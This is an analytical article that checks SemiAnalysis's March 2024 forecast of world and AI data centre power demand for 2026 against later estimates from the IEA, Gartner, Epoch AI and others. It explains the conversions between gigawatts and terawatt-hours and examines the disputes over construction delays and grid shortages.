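# SemiAnalysis's 2024 forecast of data centre power demand

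## What SemiAnalysis forecast in March 2024

On 13 March 2024, the research firm SemiAnalysis forecast that the world's data centres would need 96 gigawatts (GW) of power for their computing equipment in 2026, up from 49 GW in 2023. It expected data centres to use 4.5% of the world's electricity generation by 2030. In *AI Datacenter Energy Dilemma*, Patel, Nishball and Eliahou Ontiveros (2024) attributed nearly all of the growth through 2026 to AI. They noted that an ordinary server draws about 1 kilowatt and an AI server more than 10.

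SemiAnalysis publishes a newsletter about the chip industry and the AI companies that buy from it, and also sells its data. Customers for its *Datacenter Industry Model* include large investors, major chip companies and hyperscalers (companies such as Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Meta that run very large data centres for their own services and for cloud customers). The firm therefore had something to gain from showing that free public estimates were poor, though its paying customers would also notice if its own estimates were poor. The second half of the March 2024 report, which is behind a paywall, covers electricity prices, transformers, construction costs by component and Meta's building programme. The forecasts discussed here all come from the free first half.

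### Gigawatts, terawatt-hours and critical IT power

SemiAnalysis gave its forecast for 2026 in gigawatts, while energy agencies mostly use terawatt-hours (TWh). A gigawatt measures the rate at which equipment uses electricity. A terawatt-hour measures the amount used over time, like the kilowatt-hours on a household bill. One gigawatt drawn continuously for a year comes to 8.76 TWh, because a year has 8,760 hours. Converting between the forecast and the agencies' figures requires three more terms.

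Patel and colleagues define critical IT power as the "usable electrical capacity at the datacenter floor" for servers and network equipment. It excludes cooling and the power lost on the way to the racks. An operator has to build or rent this capacity whether or not the machines ever draw all of it. The utilisation rate is the average share of that capacity that the equipment draws. Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is all the power entering the building divided by the power its IT equipment uses, so 1.0 would mean no overhead. The industry average fell from 2.20 in 2010 to an estimated 1.55 in 2022, and most designs for AI data centres in early 2024 aimed for less than 1.3. Patel and colleagues use PUE but call it a very flawed measure, because it counts cooling inside the server as IT equipment.

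In SemiAnalysis's example, a cluster of 20,480 H100s, Nvidia's main AI chip at the time, needs 28.4 megawatts (MW) of critical IT power. At a utilisation rate of 80%, the equipment draws 22.8 MW on average. At a PUE of 1.25, the site draws 28.4 MW from the grid. Over a year, that comes to about 249,000 megawatt-hours, or a quarter of a terawatt-hour, and costs $20.7 million at average US prices. The grid figure matches the critical IT power only because 0.8 times 1.25 equals one. In a building with the 2022 average PUE of 1.55, the same cluster would draw about 35 MW from the grid.

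### The dated claims

Five of the claims carry a date and a number, or a multiple, that later evidence can check.

| Quantity | Starting point | Forecast | Due |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical IT power demand, all data centres worldwide | 49 GW in 2023 | 96 GW | 2026 |
| AI's part of that demand | none given | about 40 GW | 2026 |
| Demand for AI data centre capacity | none given | above 10 GW | early 2025 |
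| US critical IT capacity | its 2023 level | three times as much | 2027 |
| Data centres' share of world electricity generation | none given | 4.5% | 2030 |

The 96 GW is an estimate of demand. Patel and colleagues added up the power needs of the chips they expected manufacturers to ship and of everything else in the data centres. They warned that the number was "purely from chip demand, but physical datacenters tell a different story", and they expected construction to lag, with "a real power crunch coming soon". The forecast could therefore be right about demand even if builders finished well under 96 GW of capacity. But in the same passage they forecast that data centre "power capacity growth" would speed up from 12-15% a year to 25% a year, the same rate that takes 49 GW to 96 GW in three years. They didn't clearly separate demand from capacity, so it is fair to test the forecast against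 finished buildings as long as the test takes account of the difference. They also didn't say whether "by 2026" meant the start or the end of the year, a difference of nearly 20 GW at 25% annual growth.

The AI figures are slightly inconsistent. Patel and colleagues attribute 90% of the 47 GW of growth to AI, or about 42 GW, but they put all AI demand in 2026 at roughly 40 GW, including whatever existed in 2023. If 40 GW is right, AI can account for at most 85% of the growth. Rounding probably explains the gap, and no major conclusion depends on it, but it suggests that neither figure is precise to the nearest gigawatt.

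SemiAnalysis wrote that capacity in the United States "will need to triple from 2023 to 2027". This was a requirement based on the AI clusters it saw companies deploying and planning there, not a prediction that anyone would meet it.

SemiAnalysis's 2030 figure is 4.5% of "global energy generation", by which it means electricity. In the sentence just before, it contrasts its view with a scenario of 24% of "total energy generation", and a few paragraphs earlier it describes that same 24% as a share of electricity generation. The difference matters because electricity is only about a fifth of the energy that the world's final users consume. The 4.5% covers all data centres, including those that do no AI work.

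In the free half, Patel and colleagues expected the United States to get most of the AI clusters because it had cheap natural gas and power at 8.3 cents a kilowatt-hour, compared with an average of 18 cents for industry in the European Union. They saw nobody planning a gigawatt-scale cluster in Europe. They forecast that critical IT power in the United Arab Emirates would grow from 115 MW in 2022 to 330 MW by 2026.

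### Rival estimates in early 2024

Patel and colleagues presented their forecast as a correction to other estimates, some of which they thought far too low and others absurdly high.

Their example of a low estimate came from the International Energy Agency (IEA), whose energy statistics many governments rely on. The IEA's *Electricity 2024*, published in January 2024, forecast world electricity demand to 2026. Patel and colleagues took from it a figure of 90 TWh for AI data centres in 2026 and converted this into about 10 GW of critical IT power, or 7.3 million H100s. They calculated that between 2021 and the end of 2024 Nvidia alone would have shipped chips needing as much power as more than 5 million H100s, and that AI demand would pass 10 GW by early 2025. Their own AI figure for 2026 was four times the one they attributed to the IEA.

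Open Legal Blog Archive's *The IEA Electricity 2024* (2024) reproduces a long extract from the IEA's report that includes its reasoning. The agency started from sales of AI servers. Nvidia had shipped 100,000 units in 2023 that would use 7.3 TWh a year, or about 8 kilowatts each, so the "units" must be whole servers, not single chips. The IEA expected the AI industry to consume "at least ten times its demand in 2023" by 2026. Ten times 7.3 TWh is 73 TWh, so 90 TWh is roughly right. But "at least" suggests a minimum rather than a central forecast, which Patel and colleagues did not mention.

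For data centres as a whole, the IEA forecast demand of between 620 and 1,050 TWh in 2026, with a base case of just over 800 TWh, up from 460 TWh in 2022. These totals include cryptocurrency mining, which the agency put at about 110 TWh in 2022 and 160 TWh in 2026. Without mining, the base case is roughly 640 TWh. That figure is uncertain because the IEA's separate 2026 forecasts for data centres in the United States (almost 260 TWh), China (around 300 TWh) and the European Union (almost 150 TWh) alone total about 710 TWh, so either the regional figures include some mining or they are inconsistent with the global one.

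Much of this detail was lost as the forecast spread. According to the IEA's online summary, *Global electricity demand rose moderately in 2023 but is set to grow*, data centres could use more than 1,000 TWh in 2026, a figure that is close to the top of the range and still includes cryptocurrency. The Star's *Electricity demand at data centres seen doubling in three years* (2024) likewise described an increase equivalent to Germany's entire power needs. In the full forecast, that was the most demand might grow by, and the least was the equivalent of Sweden's.

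SemiAnalysis and the IEA were much closer on total demand than on AI demand. If the two factors in the 20,480-chip example applied to all data centres, 96 GW of critical IT power would mean about 840 TWh a year, about a third above the IEA's base case without cryptocurrency. The conversion is rough, since older data centres tend to have lower utilisation and higher overheads than an AI cluster, but it suggests that SemiAnalysis and the IEA disagreed mostly about how much of the demand would come from AI.

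The high estimate was a worst case in which data centres would use 7,933 TWh by 2030, or 24% of the world's electricity. Patel and colleagues accused an "alarmist camp" of recycling it from papers that predated the AI boom. The source they point to is *On Global Electricity Usage of Communication Technology* (2015), by Anders Andrae and Tomas Edler of Huawei's Swedish company, who projected electricity use from the growth of internet traffic. In their worst case, data centre traffic rises from 1,400 exabytes in 2010 to 156,000 in 2030 (an exabyte is a billion gigabytes), each exabyte costs 0.142 TWh in 2010, and efficiency improves by only 5% a year. Multiplying these together reproduces the disputed figure almost exactly:

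156,000 × 0.142 × 0.95²⁰ ≈ 7,940 TWh

The 24% is another matter. Andrae and Edler put data centres at 3-13% of world electricity in 2030, up from 1% in 2010. In their worst case, communication technology consumes so much that world production itself swells to about 61,000 TWh, and 7,933 TWh is 13% of that. To arrive at 24% one has to divide by about 33,000 TWh instead. It seems that somebody along the way set the worst-case consumption against a much more ordinary projection of world supply. (The same 33,000 TWh would make SemiAnalysis's own 4.5% equal to roughly 1,500 TWh, if its authors used one total for both percentages.)

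Andrae and Edler called their worst case "exorbitant, however not totally unrealistic" and thought that economics would probably prevent it. Their middle scenario had data centres using 2,967 TWh, or 7.5% of world electricity, according to the International Institute of Refrigeration's *Data centres electricity consumption expected to soar by 2030*. Andrae has since lowered his predictions, according to DatacenterDynamics' *Episode 3: Anders Andrae, Huawei Technologies*, but people still cite the old ones out of context. Patel and colleagues were right to reject the 24% figure, but it was never in the paper they pointed to, and their own 4.5% falls within that paper's range.

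They were ruder about the consultancy McKinsey, whose estimates they called "laughably bad" and little more than a growth rate picked at random.

Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and founder of the AI company xAI, told the Bosch Connected World conference that the AI computing power coming online seemed to be growing tenfold every six months. He predicted a shortage of the transformers that step down grid voltage and then, within a year, of electricity itself. Patel and colleagues thought he was mostly right about the shortages but wrong about the pace. They used the supply of advanced chip packaging and of the fast memory that AI chips need to estimate that total AI computing power, measured as the chips' theoretical peak, had grown by 50-60% a quarter since early 2023. That compounds to between 2.3 and 2.6 times every six months, compared with Musk's ten. Electricity use would grow more slowly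 than computing power, because newer chips do more calculations per watt.

By July 2024, a blog post, *electricity 2024 analysis and forecast* (2024), had repeated the 4.5% figure directly after the IEA's 1,000 TWh for 2026. The post credits SemiAnalysis but keeps the phrase "global energy generation", and it gives the IEA figure as data centre consumption without mentioning cryptocurrency in that sentence.

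## How the forecast was calculated

Patel and colleagues combined forecasts of chip shipments with a database of buildings. They used the forecasts to estimate how much power AI would need, and the database to determine how much capacity operators already had or were constructing.

Patel and colleagues started with the number of each AI accelerator (a chip made for training and running AI models) that they expected manufacturers to ship. In early 2024, the supply of chip packaging and memory limited how many chips anyone could sell, which made shipments easier to forecast a year or two ahead. They multiplied the shipments of each chip by the power it needs, including its share of the power used by its server and the network, and added the results to get AI's critical IT power.

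SemiAnalysis then added the demand from everything other than AI. It explains this step the least in the free half of its report, saying only that it combined the chip figures with its database to estimate AI and non-AI power. The non-AI figure is probably existing capacity minus AI's share, plus some growth.

The database covers individual sites in North America, both hyperscale and colocation (buildings whose owners rent space to other companies), with a construction forecast for each unfinished one. One copy of the report on SemiAnalysis's websites puts the number of data centres at over 1,100, and another puts it at over 3,500. An older SemiAnalysis sales page lists more than 4,000 and the current one more than 5,000, so 1,100 is probably the original figure and 3,500 a later update. The forecasts are the same in both copies of the report.

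For the rest of the world, Patel and colleagues relied mainly on regional totals from another firm, Structure Research, but also followed a few notable projects by satellite, such as up to 1,000 MW of planned data centres in Johor Bahru, Malaysia. Epoch AI's *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030* puts North America's critical IT power at 24.6 GW at the end of 2023, based on a SemiAnalysis chart, so about half of the 49 GW starting point lay outside North America.

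### The H100 example

The chip side of the calculation includes the power used by both the chips and the equipment around them. SemiAnalysis's example is a cluster of 20,480 H100s. Nvidia rates each H100 at 700 watts, and the equipment around it uses almost as much again.

| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| One server with eight H100s | 8 × (700 W + 575 W) | 10,200 W |
| The same server with its share of storage, management servers and switches | 10,200 W + 912 W | 11,112 W |
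| Power per chip | 11,112 W ÷ 8 | 1,389 W |
| Critical IT power for the cluster | 20,480 × 1,389 W | 28.4 MW |
| Average draw of the equipment | 28.4 MW × 80% utilisation | 22.8 MW |
| Average draw from the grid | 22.8 MW × PUE of 1.25 | 28.4 MW |
| Electricity in a year | 28.4 MW × 8,760 hours | 249,185 MWh |
| Cost in a year | 249,185 MWh × $83 | $20.7 million |

The yearly total uses more decimal places than the table shows. The 575 watts cover each chip's share of the server's two ordinary processors, memory and network cards. Epoch AI calculated nearly the same overhead, 1.96 times the chip's own rating compared with 1.98 here. But both calculations use Nvidia's reference design for such clusters, so the agreement isn't independent confirmation.

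At 1,389 watts per H100, the 5 million H100s' worth of chips that Nvidia would have shipped by the end of 2024 need about 7 GW. The report's claim that AI demand would pass 10 GW by early 2025 seems plausible, because the other 3 GW could have come from other makers' chips, such as Google's, from Nvidia shipping somewhat more than 5 million, or from deliveries early that year. The 40 GW forecast for 2026 is equivalent to about 29 million H100s.

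### Converting gigawatts into terawatt-hours

Utilisation and PUE cancel out in the H100 example, so each gigawatt of critical IT power uses 8.76 TWh a year. At that rate, Patel and colleagues could treat the IEA's 90 TWh for AI as about 10 GW. The same conversion turns 49 GW into 429 TWh and 96 GW into 841 TWh.

That is reasonable for a busy AI cluster but too high for data centres as a whole. Ordinary servers run well below their rated power for much of the day, and operators leave some capacity unused for customers who have not yet moved in or equipment that has not yet arrived. Old buildings have a higher PUE, which raises their power use, but usually not by enough to offset this. Epoch AI cites the Virginia utility Dominion, whose data centre customers draw 60% of their capacity on average, and experts who put the figure at 40-50%. These percentages apply to a site's whole capacity,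 including cooling.

In a conference talk, *2024 United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Smith, 2025), Sarah Smith of Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory warned about converting between data centre capacity and electricity consumption. Her laboratory reports the electricity consumed, while the industry tends to talk about the capacity of its facilities.

SemiAnalysis did not use 80% utilisation and a PUE of 1.25 for every data centre. *Energy Is All You Need*, a personal web page, contains a table for the United States that seems to come from the March 2024 report. It shows utilisation rising from 67% in 2023 to 73% in 2026, while PUE falls from 1.47 to 1.30. The table matches the claim that US capacity would have to triple between 2023 and 2027, but the page gives no source for it, so its origin is unconfirmed.

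The table below applies three sets of assumptions to the world figures. The last set assumes that AI sites match the H100 example and that all other sites have a PUE of 1.5 and draw 40-60% of full capacity. It also assumes that AI made up 5 GW of the 49 GW in 2023, about the same proportion as in North America.

| Assumptions | 49 GW in 2023 | 96 GW in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 80% utilisation and a PUE of 1.25 everywhere | 429 TWh | 841 TWh |
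| The US utilisation and PUE for each year | 423 TWh | 798 TWh |
| AI sites as in the example, other sites at 40-60% of full capacity | 275-391 TWh | 645-792 TWh |

The last row is probably the most accurate. The US table gives 196 TWh for US data centres in 2023, whereas Smith gave 176 TWh. Dividing Smith's figure by the table's 22.6 GW of US critical IT power gives 7.8 TWh per gigawatt, and at that rate the world's 49 GW would have used about 382 TWh. On that basis, the simple conversion is about 12% too high for 2023. The error should shrink as AI makes up a larger share of capacity, if AI clusters are as busy as the example assumes.

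### AI's share of the growth

The forecast's 40 GW of AI demand in 2026 is too small to make up 90% of the growth. It could make up at most 85%, even if there had been no AI capacity in 2023. Epoch AI's reading of the SemiAnalysis chart gives 2.5 GW of AI capacity that year in North America alone, which lowers the maximum to 80%. AI would need about 45 GW in 2026 to account for 90% of the growth, which is too far from "~40" to be explained by rounding. Perhaps the 90% refers to something broader, since "AI-related demand" might include the ordinary servers and storage that AI services use.

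The report charts AI and non-AI power for each year, and *Energy Is All You Need* appears to transcribe that chart. In the transcription, AI power rises from 7 GW in 2023 to 40 GW in 2026, and non-AI power rises from 42 GW to 56 GW, so AI accounts for about 70% of the growth. The transcription looks rough. Every value is a whole number of gigawatts, so the values may have been estimated from the heights of the bars. The 2024 figure for AI is 14 GW, but Patel and colleagues expected AI demand to pass 10 GW only by early 2025.

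The 40 GW figure is the easier of the two to believe. It implies that non-AI capacity would grow by 6-10% a year, depending on how much AI capacity there was in 2023. According to Epoch AI, SemiAnalysis expected 8% a year in North America through 2028. If AI caused 90% of the increase, non-AI capacity would grow by less than 5 GW in three years, or 3-4% a year. That would be a sharp slowdown, which Patel and colleagues never mention.

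### Strengths and weaknesses of counting chips

The great advantage of this method is that it can detect a sudden boom in demand. Extending the old growth rate of 12-15% a year from 49 GW would have given 69-75 GW in 2026, at least 21 GW below SemiAnalysis's figure. Past electricity use was an especially poor guide in 2024. Mytton explains in *AI data center energy in 2026* that consumption rose slowly in the 2010s because companies moved their work from inefficient server rooms into efficient cloud data centres. AI companies start out in efficient buildings, so they cannot make the same saving.

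Companies also order chips before the chips use any electricity. Smith thought forecasters could base estimates for the next three or four years on orders and buildings under construction, but that longer-range estimates were much more speculative. By that standard, SemiAnalysis had a fairly solid basis for its 2026 forecast and a much weaker one for 2030.

The method depends on shipment forecasts that outsiders can't check. Patel and colleagues note that Wall Street analysts expected Nvidia to ship more than 3 million GPUs (graphics processing units, such as the H100) in 2024, which would need over 4.2 GW. They call that estimate "very wrong" but do not give their own in the free half of the article. If their shipment forecast was off by 20%, the AI figure for 2026 would be off by 8 GW.

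Even past shipments are uncertain. The Berkeley laboratory also counts equipment, using data from commercial research firms. In *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report*, Smith, Hubbard and colleagues (2026) lowered the laboratory's estimates for earlier years, mainly because the reported figures for GPU shipments in 2023 and 2024 had fallen and because they had changed their assumptions about the power AI servers use when answering requests. They now estimate that US data centres used 192 TWh in 2024. The table in *Energy Is All You Need* gives 241 TWh for that year, a quarter more.

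The power per chip is an assumption too, and measurements suggest that it is somewhat high. Latif, Newkirk and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical Measurements of AI Training Power Demand on a GPU-Accelerated Node*, tested an eight-H100 server at Brookhaven National Laboratory. The manufacturer's maximum was 10.2 kilowatts, which Patel and colleagues describe as the expected average. The server never drew more than about 8.5 kilowatts, even in a stress test. It typically drew 7.9 kilowatts while training a language model and 4.7 while training an image classifier in small batches. Latif and colleagues tested only one server, and other configurations would give somewhat different results. But *Empirically-Calibrated H100 Node Power Models for Reducing Uncertainty in AI Training Energy* (2025) also reports errors of 27-37% in estimates of training power based on manufacturers' ratings.

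This affects estimates of gigawatts less than estimates of terawatt-hours. Operators usually reserve power according to the manufacturer's rating, because running short is worse than having some to spare, so the rating is a sensible basis for estimating critical IT power. But they could reserve less per server. Brookhaven supplies 70 kilowatts to each rack of five such servers, and Latif and colleagues calculated that it could add a sixth without using up the intended safety margin. If many operators added servers in this way, the same number of chips would need fewer gigawatts.

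For electricity, SemiAnalysis's 80% utilisation rate already corrects much of the excess by reducing the 10.2 kilowatts to 8.2, close to what Latif and colleagues measured for the language model. But few chips train language models all day. Smith and colleagues assume that AI servers use 80% of their computing capacity when training but only 20% when answering users' requests. These are shares of computing work, so they aren't directly comparable with SemiAnalysis's utilisation rate, which is a share of power. In their forecast for 2030, raising that 20% to 30%, together with the power the servers draw when idle, adds more than 20% to US data centre electricity use. Cutting shipments of AI chips by 15% reduces it by only about 10%.

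Counting accelerators can also miss the demand AI creates for other hardware. Mytton points out that AI agents, which split a job into many steps and use other software, need many more ordinary processors than a chatbot does. SemiAnalysis's method would have to include that demand either in the allowance for equipment around each chip or in the non-AI figure, and in early 2024 there was little experience on which to base an estimate.

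Finally, the method assumes that buyers install chips soon after receiving them. A chip in a warehouse uses no electricity, and buyers who cannot find space may eventually order fewer chips. Patel and colleagues knew that space would be a problem, because AI could not always use all of a data centre's existing capacity. Most colocation data centres could supply only about 12 kilowatts per rack, barely enough for one eight-H100 server, so some operators left whole rows empty to put two servers in the next one. Meta had halted planned data centres to redesign them for AI.

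Data centres often take longer to build than their developers promise. Knuhtsen, Barkin and Ontiveros (2026), who work for SemiAnalysis, write in *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled* that delivering a data centre can take more than four years from the purchase of the land. They report that the developer of a New Jersey site for the cloud company Nebius promised 100 MW by the end of 2025 but had about 25 MW running in mid-December. In *US Data Center Power Demand Projected to Double by 2027* (2026), Goldman Sachs expects only 50-60% of the capacity scheduled for the next one to two years to open on time. Knuhtsen and colleagues reject a similar estimate from another firm because it counts speculative projects that were never likely to open in 2026.

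## The 2026 forecast against what was built

By the end of 2026, the world's data centres will probably have about 80 to 110 GW of critical IT power, so SemiAnalysis's forecast of 96 GW looks roughly right. The range is wide because estimates count different things, and figures for the full year won't appear until 2027.

Chip sales and finished buildings need separate tests, because chips can wait for space and halls can stand empty.

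### World capacity from 2023 to 2026

Two organisations publish worldwide figures in gigawatts. The IEA's *Key Questions on Energy and AI*, from April 2026, gives installed capacity up to 2025. In June, the research firm Gartner (2026) estimated "data center power demand" for 2025 and 2026.

| Measure, in GW | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patel and colleagues, forecast of critical IT power | 49 | – | – | 96 |
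| IEA, installed IT equipment | 57 | 68 | 82 | – |
| IEA, the same without enterprise data centres | 44 | 54 | 67 | – |
| IEA, IT equipment plus cooling and other overheads | 83 | 97 | 114 | – |
| Gartner, power demand | – | – | 104 | 132 |

The IEA bases its IT figure on shipments of servers, storage and network equipment. This leaves out rack space that operators have built but not filled, so the figure should be somewhat lower than critical IT power for the same buildings. But the IEA includes enterprise data centres, which organisations run for their own use, whereas SemiAnalysis tracks hyperscale and colocation sites. The IEA also checks its shipment figures against data from several other firms, including SemiAnalysis, so the two estimates aren't fully independent.

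Gartner doesn't define its gigawatts, but they almost certainly include cooling. Its forecast of 565 TWh for 2026 is an average draw of about 64 GW, or 49% of the 132 GW. The percentage is the same for 2025, and close to the IEA's 48% for whole facilities, which include cooling. Tom's Hardware's *AI servers will consume more power than all conventional data center hardware* describes the gigawatts as capacity not yet built or connected. Some of the 132 GW was unfinished in June, but the 104 GW for 2025 can't have been, because the electricity already used that year also averaged 49% of it.

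Comparing Gartner's 132 GW with the forecast 96 GW therefore requires subtracting cooling. "Cooling and other infrastructure" accounts for 195 of Gartner's 565 TWh, and removing the same share of the 132 GW leaves 86 GW. That probably removes too much, because Gartner has no separate category for storage and network equipment. Dividing the 132 GW by the IEA's average PUE of 1.38 instead gives 96 GW.

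Gartner's 565 TWh is about two thirds of the 841 TWh that SemiAnalysis's conversion gives for 96 GW. The gap is weak evidence against the 96 GW forecast, because the conversion assumes that equipment draws 80% of its critical IT power, while the IEA's figures imply that it draws about half.

SemiAnalysis's own later statements are harder to interpret. In October 2026, *Datacenters 2027* (Ontiveros, Knuhtsen and Patel, 2026) described 50 GW as "essentially the global cumulative datacenter market up through 2024". But SemiAnalysis had originally put the global total at 49 GW in 2023, and growth of 25% would have taken it to 61 GW in 2024. Growth can hardly have stopped that year, since the IEA puts it at 19%, or 23% without enterprise sites. Either SemiAnalysis has lowered its baseline or it meant the comparison only as a rough indication of scale. SemiAnalysis sells its current totals for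 2025 and 2026 and doesn't give them in the free part of the article.

SemiAnalysis publishes some of its figures for the United States. *US Grid Constraints* (Ontiveros, Orejas et al., 2026) forecast that the country would add 21 GW of data centres in 2026. It refers to "gross" power demand, so the 21 GW may include cooling. If it does, the critical IT power would be about 16 GW at a PUE of 1.3.

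The table below gives four rough estimates for the end of 2026, based on these figures. The first two rows extend the IEA's series by a year, using either its growth rate for 2025 or the slower average rate in its projection to 2030. The last row assumes that the rest of the world adds 6 GW, as the IEA says it did in 2025.

| Basis | Critical IT power at the end of 2026 |
|---|---|
| IEA, all data centres | 95-99 GW |
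| IEA, without enterprise data centres | 78-83 GW |
| Gartner, with cooling removed | 86-96 GW |
| IEA for 2025, plus US additions from Ontiveros and colleagues and 6 GW elsewhere | 104-109 GW |

All four figures are within about 20% of the forecast and above the 69-75 GW that the old growth rate would have produced. If the 96 GW covered every kind of data centre, the forecast was almost exact. If it covered only hyperscale and colocation sites, as SemiAnalysis's database does, it appears to have been 13-18 GW too high, based on the IEA's figures.

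Growth was probably a little slower than SemiAnalysis expected. It forecast 47 GW of additions in three years, while the two IEA series give 34-42 GW. The forecast also holds up only if "by 2026" meant the end of the year, because the IEA's broadest count of IT equipment was 82 GW at the start of 2026.

A change of plan by one customer, Microsoft, made some difference. SemiAnalysis reported that Microsoft had frozen several of its own building projects, even though the sites had already secured energy and approvals, and that this immediately affected its capacity for 2025 and 2026. Nobody could have predicted the freeze from chip counts.

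### AI's 10 GW and 40 GW

The best evidence for AI alone comes from chip sales. Epoch AI estimates that all the AI chips sold by the end of 2025 would need about 30 GW if they ran at full power at once. It multiplied the number of each type of chip by its rated power, then multiplied the total by 2.5 to cover servers, networks, cooling and other overheads.

Business Today (2026) reports a nearly identical figure from Stanford, 29.6 GW, of which the chips take 11.8 GW. The ratio of the two is also 2.5, so this is probably Epoch AI's estimate again rather than an independent one. Business Today says that data centres "were using" this power, but Epoch AI's figure is the most the chips could draw.

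The 30 GW includes cooling, so it isn't directly comparable with SemiAnalysis's forecast of critical IT power. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) assumes a PUE at peak load of about 1.2 for hyperscalers and 1.4 for other operators. On those assumptions, the chips would need 21 to 25 GW of critical IT power. SemiAnalysis's H100 example, with 1,389 watts of critical IT power for each 700-watt chip, gives 23 GW.

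SemiAnalysis expected AI demand to pass 10 GW by early 2025. *What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026) says that the power requirements of data centres have roughly doubled every year. Halving the figure for the end of 2025 gives about 12 GW for the end of 2024, and the 2024 figure would be higher if growth in 2025 was slower than that. The forecast therefore seems right for chips sold.

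The forecast may have been too early if only chips in use are counted. Modern Power Systems reports an estimate by Epoch AI and EPRI, a research institute for the electricity industry, that the United States had about 5 GW of AI power capacity in August 2025. If that was half the world's total, the world reached 10 GW only around then. The US figure is hard to reconcile with 30 GW worldwide four months later. The gap may partly exist because Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* counts chips that manufacturers have delivered but buyers haven't necessarily switched on. Most of its individual estimates could also be wrong by a factor of about 1.5 in either direction.

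Whether the forecast of 40 GW for 2026 was accurate depends on how fast AI capacity grew that year. Gartner expects AI servers to use 84% more electricity in 2026 than in 2025, while the IEA puts the growth of AI-focused data centres in 2025 at 50%.

| Growth in 2026 | AI's critical IT power at the end of the year |
|---|---|
| 50% | 32-38 GW |
| 84% | 39-46 GW |
| 100% | 43-50 GW |

Forty gigawatts is in the middle of these results. Gartner's electricity figures are also compatible with it. They put AI servers' consumption at 175 TWh in 2026, an average of 20 GW. If the servers' capacity grew by 84% during the year to reach 40 GW in December, it would average about 30 GW, and they would be drawing two thirds of it. That is less than the 80% in SemiAnalysis's example but not implausible. A few companies account for a large part of the total. Epoch AI cites outside forecasts that OpenAI and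 Anthropic will each have 5-6 GW by the end of the year.

Gartner's split is also relevant to the claim that AI would cause 90% of the growth. Gartner expects conventional servers to use 195 TWh in 2026, up from 193 TWh, while AI servers add 80 TWh, so AI would account for nearly all the growth in servers' electricity use. SemiAnalysis's 40 GW figure allowed for non-AI capacity to grow by 6-10% a year. That now looks too fast, although operators can add capacity without using much more electricity.

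### The tripling of US capacity

SemiAnalysis wrote that US capacity would have to triple between 2023 and 2027. The IEA puts the country's installed IT equipment at 26 GW in 2023, 31 GW in 2024 and 39 GW in 2025. Adding SemiAnalysis's figure for 2026 to the 2025 total gives 55-60 GW, a little more than double the 2023 level, so capacity won't have tripled by the start of 2027.

A tripling by the end of 2027 is quite likely. Three times 26 GW is 78 GW, which would require another 18-23 GW in 2027. SemiAnalysis expects about that much to be added in 2026 and forecasts faster construction in 2027. The unsourced table on *Energy Is All You Need* starts from 22.6 GW, which would lower the target to 68 GW.

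BloombergNEF, an energy research firm, found that US installed data centre capacity topped 47 GW at the end of 2025, 16% more than it had forecast, Utility Dive reports. The largest gap was in Texas, which had an estimated 8.9 GW against a forecast of 7.4 GW. The 47 GW total falls between the IEA's figures of 39 GW for US equipment alone and 52 GW with cooling, so it may not measure quite the same thing as either.

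SemiAnalysis was right that the United States would get the largest share. The IEA estimates that the world added 25 GW of IT equipment between 2023 and 2025, including 13 GW in the United States, 6 GW in China and 2 GW in Europe.

The forecast of 330 MW for the United Arab Emirates by 2026 looks doubtful. The IEA estimates only about 200 MW of IT equipment for the whole Middle East in 2025. But the IEA divides its world total among regions partly by using market data, which is a poor way to measure a small country with a few large sites.

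### The dispute over delays

In early 2026, several reports suggested that much of the year's planned capacity would open late. Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026) covered a study by the data firm Sightline Climate, which found up to 11 GW of the world's 2026 capacity still at the announcement stage with no sign of construction. Data centres typically take 12-18 months to build, so little of that capacity could open on time. For the United States, Sightline estimated that builders had started on only about 5 of the 12 GW due in 2026. Bloomberg used the figures in April, and other news sites soon turned them into a claim that half of the country's new data centres had been cancelled.

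In June, Knuhtsen and colleagues replied for SemiAnalysis that Sightline had missed most of the construction. They found from satellite images that the two largest hyperscalers alone were building more than 5 GW for themselves. They thought Sightline's sample consisted mostly of large, publicly announced projects, which are the most likely to be delayed.

Many of those projects were never realistic candidates for 2026. One developer announced a 5 GW campus called Data City, with 300 MW due that year, but Knuhtsen and colleagues found no physical progress. Another, Cloudburst, planned to open 50 MW of a 1.2 GW site in Texas in 2026, but some public estimates counted all 1.2 GW. By April, the Texas grid operator was assessing requests for more than 410 GW of new connections, nearly five times the state's record peak demand. Even serious projects can have far more capacity planned than running.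 Epoch AI's *AI energy use* lists OpenAI's Stargate programme at more than 9 GW by 2029, of which 0.3 GW was operating in April 2026.

SemiAnalysis's main evidence that delays hadn't affected its forecast was how little the forecast had changed in six months. Its estimate of hyperscalers' own capacity in North America at the end of 2026 had changed by about 1%, and its estimate for colocation by less than 5%. This shows that the firm had already allowed for the delays it later saw, but not that its forecast was accurate.

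A later report, *Up to 50% of data center capacity slated for 2026* (Patrizio, 2026), describes a study of 777 large projects in which the energy data firm Currence expected 30-50% of the year's capacity to be late. Currence found 16 GW due in 2026, with 5 GW under construction and 11 GW only announced. The 11 GW and the 12-18 month building time are the same as Sightline's, so the two studies may share data, and Currence's shouldn't count as independent confirmation of Sightline's. Currence also reported that more than a quarter of the capacity expected in 2025 missed its completion date.

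That finding is compatible with BloombergNEF's surprise at how much the United States built in 2025. Developers can miss many of their completion dates and still finish more than forecasters expected, if they announce enough projects. SemiAnalysis is probably right about the total for 2026, since it expects the country to finish 21 GW, more than the 12 GW of planned projects that Sightline found. If a quarter of those 21 GW were late, the world total would fall by about 5 GW, too little to change the conclusion about the 96 GW forecast.

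### The power crunch

The United States got the power crunch that SemiAnalysis predicted. Ontiveros and colleagues calculate that the country's grids add barely 15 GW a year of generation that operators can count on at peak times. Data centres have to share this with factories and every other new customer. Ontiveros and colleagues found that, after allowing for the reserves that grids must keep, spare capacity was close to zero in mid-2026 and would turn negative by 2027.

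Besides a lack of generation, data centres face long waits for grid connections and equipment. Knuhtsen and colleagues report waits of 7-10 years for a grid connection in several metropolitan areas. Manufacturers quote three to five years for one component of large transformers, and many other items take more than a year. Ontiveros and colleagues describe utilities that promise a customer 500 MW for 2027 and later say they can't deliver it until 2029 because the equipment isn't available. Elon Musk expected the transformer shortage, but his prediction that companies would run out of electricity for their chips in 2025 was too pessimistic.

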